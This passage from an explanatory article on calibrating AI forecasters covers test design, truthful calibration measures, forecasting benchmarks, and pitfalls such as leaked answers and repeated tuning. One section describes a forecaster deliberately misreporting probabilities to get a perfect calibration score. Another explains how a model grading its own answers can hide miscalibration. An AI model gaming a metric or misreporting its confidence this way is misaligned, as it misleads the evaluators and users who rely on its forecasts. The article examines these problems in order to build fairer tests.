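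Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two skills. The first was detecting how concentrated their own probabilities are, which they can do on any question, so it appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. The second was recognizing where they tend to be wrong, which is more like what an outsider could learn from their record. It appeared later and applied only to questions similar to those in training. All ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and none could reason before answering, so the balance between the two skills may be different in the largest systems.

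### A better estimate or only a better report

Calibration training could improve a model's estimate of whether it is right, or it could just teach the model to report an estimate it already had. A first test is whether AUROC rises, because a recalibration map that keeps the ratings in the same order can lower the calibration error but can't raise AUROC. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the error fell and AUROC didn't rise, so a map could have achieved the same improvement.

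Damani and colleagues' model passed this test on HotpotQA, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50, no better than chance, under the ordinary reward. But in the model trained with the ordinary reward, the average probability of the words in the answer had an AUROC of 0.72. On this task, calibration training may therefore mainly have taught the model to state information that its word probabilities already contained. This would fit Miao and Ungar's finding that stated confidence reflects little of a model's internal signals of accuracy.

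The results on unfamiliar datasets are better evidence of a new ability. There, the trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, while the ordinary model's word probabilities and separate classifiers trained on its answers scored no higher than 0.60. But the two models gave different answers, so part of the difference could come from one model's errors being easier to recognize.

Yax and colleagues' results suggest a mixture of both. The models already had information about their own consistency before they were trained to rate themselves, since consistency is a property of their answers, and a probe halfway through the network could still track it. Training added information about where they tend to fail, but this did not generalize far beyond the training questions. It also isn't clear that this new information would influence a model's answers, because the extra weights only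 predicted accuracy, and the models could no longer answer questions with those weights switched on.

A more direct test would be to train the same kind of probe on a model's activations before and after calibration training, using the same questions and answers. If the probe does equally well both times, training has probably changed only the confidence the model states. That change can still be useful, because people see the stated confidence and not the activations. But it won't help with a wrong answer that the model gives every time, unless the activations already indicate that the answer is doubtful.

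## Testing whether self-correction works

A correction can lower a system's calibration error without making its probabilities more useful. This can happen when developers test the correction on the same questions they used to fit it, or choose a measure that rewards vague forecasts. A fair test compares several versions of one system on questions whose answers nobody knew when the developers chose the corrections.

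### Comparing four versions of one system

Suppose the developers have a log of predictions that resolved by the end of June. They leave one version of the system unchanged, fit Platt scaling to the log for the second and a hierarchical model for the third, and retrain the fourth on the same outcomes. They then freeze all four and give them the same new questions from July onwards. Adding a forecaster that always states the log's base rate helps, because a version that can't beat it provides no useful information about individual cases.

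Testing every version on the same questions makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the system says 90% where the right figure is 70%, and a correction lowers it to 70%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.04. If both versions forecast the same events, the gain reaches two standard errors after about 84 independent questions. If each version gets its own questions, each needs about 420, because one set may be easier than the other. Smaller differences require more questions. Distinguishing a correct 70% forecast from a 75% one takes about 1,340 shared questions, so a test with a few hundred may show that correction helps without showing which correction is best.

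The developers should report results separately for familiar topics, new topics and later periods. Results on familiar topics show whether the correction works at all. The hierarchical model should have its largest advantage over the simple map on topics with a few outcomes in the log, and little advantage on topics with none. To test for drift, the developers need later questions on the familiar topics. Otherwise, they can't tell a change over time from a change of subject.

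New kinds of question can be as hard for AI systems as new topics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes a test run about a year earlier by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. One example is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A correction fitted to ordinary questions may not work on conditional ones.

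If the system answers questions instead of forecasting fixed events, retraining may change its answers, so the confidence ratings before and after refer to different claims. The retrained version might even look better calibrated because it now gives answers that are obviously wrong. Developers can deal with this by also reporting accuracy and by asking every version to rate the same set of answers.

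*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* comes close to this design, although it has no hierarchical version. It asked models how likely biological hypotheses were, given some evidence, when half of the hypotheses were true. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but their Brier scores weren't significantly better than the 0.25 you get by always answering 50%. Telling models to start from a prior of 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse. The three models retrained with proper scoring rules improved in both calibration and ranking, and their Brier scores were below 0.25 in every domain.

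### Measures that reward the wrong forecasts

A well-informed forecaster can have a far higher expected calibration error (ECE) than one who always states the base rate. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a forecaster states the exact probability of each of 100 such events. Her forecasts all differ, so without binning, ECE compares each one with a single outcome, either 0 or 1. Her ECE will average about 0.48, while someone who says 50% every time will average about 0.04.

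Binning reduces this difference but doesn't remove the incentive. Hartline and colleagues prove that under the standard calibration measures, replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

A system that sees outcomes as they arrive can also improve its calibration score by deliberately misreporting its probabilities. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, describe a forecaster who faces a run of fair coin flips, then events that certainly won't happen, then events that certainly will. Suppose there are 100 of each and 56 of the coins land heads. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%, and her ECE is 0.02 because there were six more heads than expected. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for twelve of the events she knows won't happen. Exactly half of her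 112 forecasts of 50% come true, so her ECE is 0, but the twelve deliberately false forecasts make her Brier score 0.01 worse.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows that the difference can be much larger. In its example, the honest forecaster's average error doesn't shrink as the test gets longer, while the strategic forecaster gets a perfect score.

The Brier score doesn't reward these tricks, but the retrained version may score better only because its answers on the subject have become more accurate. The developers should therefore also report reliability and resolution separately. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so it can't show whether a map has made the probabilities more or less calibrated.

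For this reason, a large fall in ECE needs supporting evidence. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) retrained a language model and reduced its ECE from 0.174 to 0.0525. The model could have achieved a similar reduction by learning to state the base rate. But disruptions were more common where the retrained model gave higher probabilities, so it was also distinguishing cases where disruption was more likely from those where it was less likely.

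### Calibration measures that reward honesty

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is truthful in this sense, but it isn't a calibration measure, because a calibrated forecaster's score doesn't approach zero as the number of forecasts grows. Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that has both properties when all the forecasts are made before any outcomes are known. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB:

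ATB = average over q of [(Σ below q (pᵢ − yᵢ))² + (Σ at or above q (pᵢ − yᵢ))²] / N²

The cutoff q splits the forecasts into two bins, and the average runs over every cutoff from 0 to 1. The forecaster with a hundred predictions made 50 forecasts of 90%, of which 35 came true, and 50 forecasts of 10%, of which 15 came true. For any cutoff between 10% and 90%, the total error is +10 in one bin and −10 in the other, which gives (100 + 100)/100² = 0.02. For other cutoffs, all the forecasts are in one bin and the errors cancel. The average is therefore 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Correcting her forecasts to 70% and 30% reduces the average to 0.

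ATB is truthful because of how it treats chance. The usual squared version of ECE divides each bin's squared total by the number of forecasts in the bin. Chance then contributes roughly the same amount for every bin in use, so a forecaster who uses ten bins has about ten times as much chance error as one who says 50% every time. ATB leaves out that division. If the outcomes are independent and their true probabilities are πᵢ, the expected contribution from chance is

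Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) / N²

This doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports. She can reduce only the remaining part, which is zero if she is honest.

ATB removes a forecaster's incentive to hide what it knows, but barely rewards it for knowing more. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, if the 100 events are a random sample, the expected ATB is 0.0024 for the honest forecaster and 0.0025 for the one who always says 50%. Testers still need a proper score to tell which forecaster knows more.

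Language models often give a confidence only for the answer they chose. A system that changes its probabilities may also change its chosen answer, and with it the event on which it is scored. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no predictions isn't truthful when applied to this confidence, and gives a corrected version.

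When outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure can be perfectly truthful if it also reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters in the long run. Gokul and colleagues explain why with an example of n coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. In the rare case that every coin lands tails, an honest forecaster has given n forecasts of 50% for heads with no successes, so her record looks badly miscalibrated. If she keeps saying 50% during the certain events, half of her 50% forecasts come true and her record looks perfect.

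This happens only once in 2ⁿ tries, so the gain from lying can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct nearly truthful measures by subtracting an allowance for chance error from an ordinary calibration measure and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The impossibility result therefore matters much less in practice than the choice of measure, because ECE gives a large reward for lying that better measures can make negligible.

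### What miscalibration costs the people who use the forecasts

Two systems with the same calibration error can do their users different amounts of harm. Suppose an event happens in 60 of 100 high-risk cases and 25 of 100 low-risk cases. System A predicts 50% for the high-risk group and 35% for the low-risk group, while system B predicts 70% and 15%. Every forecast is off by 10 percentage points, so both systems have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10, and their Brier scores are equal.

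Each user can pay for a precaution that prevents all the damage from an event. The first user's precaution costs 1 and prevents damage of 5, so it is worth buying when the probability of the event is above 20%. The second user's costs 11 and prevents damage of 20, so the threshold is 55%.

| User | Total cost with A | Total cost with B | Total cost using the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts above 20% | 200 | 225 | 200 |
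| Acts above 55% | 1,700 | 1,600 | 1,700 |

The first user is worse off if she trusts B, because she leaves the low-risk cases unprotected when B gives them 15%. The second user does better with B, because A never gives a probability above 50%, so she would never act if she relied on it.

An underconfident system like A wastes some of its information, but it can't leave users worse off than the base rate of 42.5%. Its forecasts always lie between the base rate and the true frequency, so they lead to either the same decision as the base rate or a better one. An overconfident system like B can do harm because its forecasts go past the true frequency, and some users would make better decisions by ignoring them.

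*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) quantifies this concern with the U-calibration error, which is the most that any decision-maker with payoffs in a fixed range could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of always using the base rate. In this example, the error is zero for A and positive for B.

Forecasts that beat the base rate on the Brier score can still lead to worse decisions than the base rate would. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, when half the events happen. Her Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Suppose a gambler can bet on each event, winning 0.9 if it happens and losing 0.1 if it doesn't, or take the other side of the bet. A gambler who trusts the forecasts wins 0.3 per round on average, while one who always bets on the event wins 0.4. A recalibration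 map that turned 0% into 20% and 100% into 80% would fix this, because betting on the event is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so a gambler who trusted the new forecasts would bet on it every time.

Good calibration limits how much any user can lose by relying on forecasts instead of the base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, this loss is on average at most four times the ECE. But users can do well even with forecasts that look miscalibrated. Suppose half the events happen, and a forecaster moves each 50% forecast by a different tiny amount towards the correct outcome. No two forecasts now match, so her ECE without bins rises from 0 to about 0.5, although no user is worse off.

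Testing only decisions with a single threshold is nearly as good as testing every possible decision, because the worst loss among a standard set of these decisions is always at least half the U-calibration error. A tester can therefore calculate the loss at each threshold and find the largest. The test should also include a proper score, since a system that always states the base rate gets a perfect U-calibration score.

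### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The largest tests of AI forecasting measure overall accuracy, and the best entries are usually systems that combine several models with search tools and corrections. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers were unknown when systems submitted their forecasts.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The p-value for the difference was 0.41 for the top system, built by Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results don't prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters, because a test with too few questions could miss a real difference.

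The Brier Index alone can't show whether a system is calibrated. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Always saying 50% would score 50. Harford explains that a badly underconfident forecaster could get 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that never did. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always said 89% or 11% would get almost the same score.

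The comparison with people is also indirect. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, answered none of the same questions as the latest models. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

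Good Judgment also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. *The copier line* calculates that submitting those prices would score 70.93 on the market questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median and one of Cassi's entries beat the market in separate tests without that correction. A system that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated without having learned anything about its own errors.

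Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. The table shows the average score of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
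| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Bots that gave a single model some news and a standard prompt didn't reach the top ten, though they had in every earlier tournament in the series. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26 in the summer tournament (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker forecasters made the average much worse. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

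### What is known about their calibration

There is much less evidence on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the developers' reports they checked, so it has to come from outside tests. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked seven model versions for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. The average of their forecasts was broadly calibrated, with errors at some probabilities but no consistent bias. Individual models may still have been miscalibrated, because averaging can cancel their errors.

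The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result given the highest probability came true in 49.8% of the forecasts with the lowest confidence ratings and 73.1% of those with the highest. These ratings helped identify good forecasts, but *LLM-SoccerArena* cautions against reading them as probabilities of being right.

Corrections appear to benefit complete forecasting systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that Platt scaling improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from two tournaments and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant.

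The same summary describes a claim of superhuman forecasting that depended on such a correction. On 177 past questions, a language model's Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.0934, but the researchers didn't apply it to the crowd's forecasts. A fair comparison would correct both or neither. The result also failed to replicate in an informal test on other questions.

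A correction can also depend on the question. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) trains a separate model with about one billion parameters that takes the question and a larger model's forecast and produces a refined forecast. Unlike Platt scaling, this model can adjust an 80% forecast about politics differently from one about sport. It also works with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. It would be a useful fifth version in the four-way test, although it can overfit far more easily than Platt scaling, which has only two parameters.

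### Showing a model its own record

A simpler idea is to put the model's record in its prompt and tell it, for example, that only 70% of its 90% forecasts came true. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. In a survey of people who had built bots for a 2025 tournament, *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 34% of the prize winners had their bots look up similar resolved questions, compared with none of the others. Among the winners, the practice made little difference. Two-thirds of the winners also reviewed their bots' logs by hand, and some found bugs involving units or dates, which shows that people can learn from a bot's record but doesn't show that the bot can.

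Careful developers probably do many things differently, so only an experiment can isolate the effect of showing a model its record. The experiment would compare forecasts made with four prompts: the ordinary prompt, one that adds the model's true record, one that adds another system's record, and one that adds only a general warning about overconfidence. If the warning works as well as the true record, the model isn't using the record's details. The developers should also compare the results with Platt scaling fitted to the same record, which takes little compute and can't affect the model's reasoning. The instruction to start from a prior of 50% improved calibration but worsened ranking, so advice in a prompt can have side effects that Platt scaling avoids.

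If the model marks its own answers, the record may be wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right. If it marks those 70 as right, along with 10 of the 30 wrong ones, its record will show 80 successes. A correction based on that record will lower its confidence to 80%, which is still 10 points too high. If the same model marks the next test and makes the same mistakes, the corrected system will appear perfectly calibrated. Detecting the problem requires an independent grader, or at least a human check of a random sample.

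### Leaked answers and repeated tuning

Answers that leak into a backtest can distort the correction as well as the test. Suppose a system makes 100 forecasts at 95%. For half of them, its search results contained the answer, and it was right every time. For the other half, it was right 80% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so a recalibration map fitted to these forecasts will lower 95% only to 90%, even though future forecasts at that level should be lowered to 80%. Telling the model to ignore what it knows isn't enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know the outcomes.

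Even without leaks, a test loses value as developers keep tuning against it. Hindustan Times describes how they can run a bot on the same past question many times, changing its instructions or information each time. This is useful for development, but some changes will improve the score by luck. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that make no real difference and tests each on 300 questions, where the per-question difference in Brier score from the original bot has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the 20 will typically appear to improve the score by about 0.011, more than two-thirds of the gain that Metaculus found from Platt scaling.

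Public leaderboards have a similar problem because they test so many systems. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that with enough evaluations, one system will pass the human score by chance.

Tuning towards a substitute for real outcomes can also make forecasts worse. Metaculus optimized a prompt for GPT-4.1 to match the human community's forecasts, and it matched them better than the original prompt did. But in a live tournament with about 350 questions, the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question, while the original averaged 4.71. Developers of a self-correcting system can avoid both problems by tuning on old questions as much as they like, choosing one final version of each correction, and scoring it once on questions that were unresolved when they chose it. If they then change the correction in response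 to the results, they need new questions for the next test.
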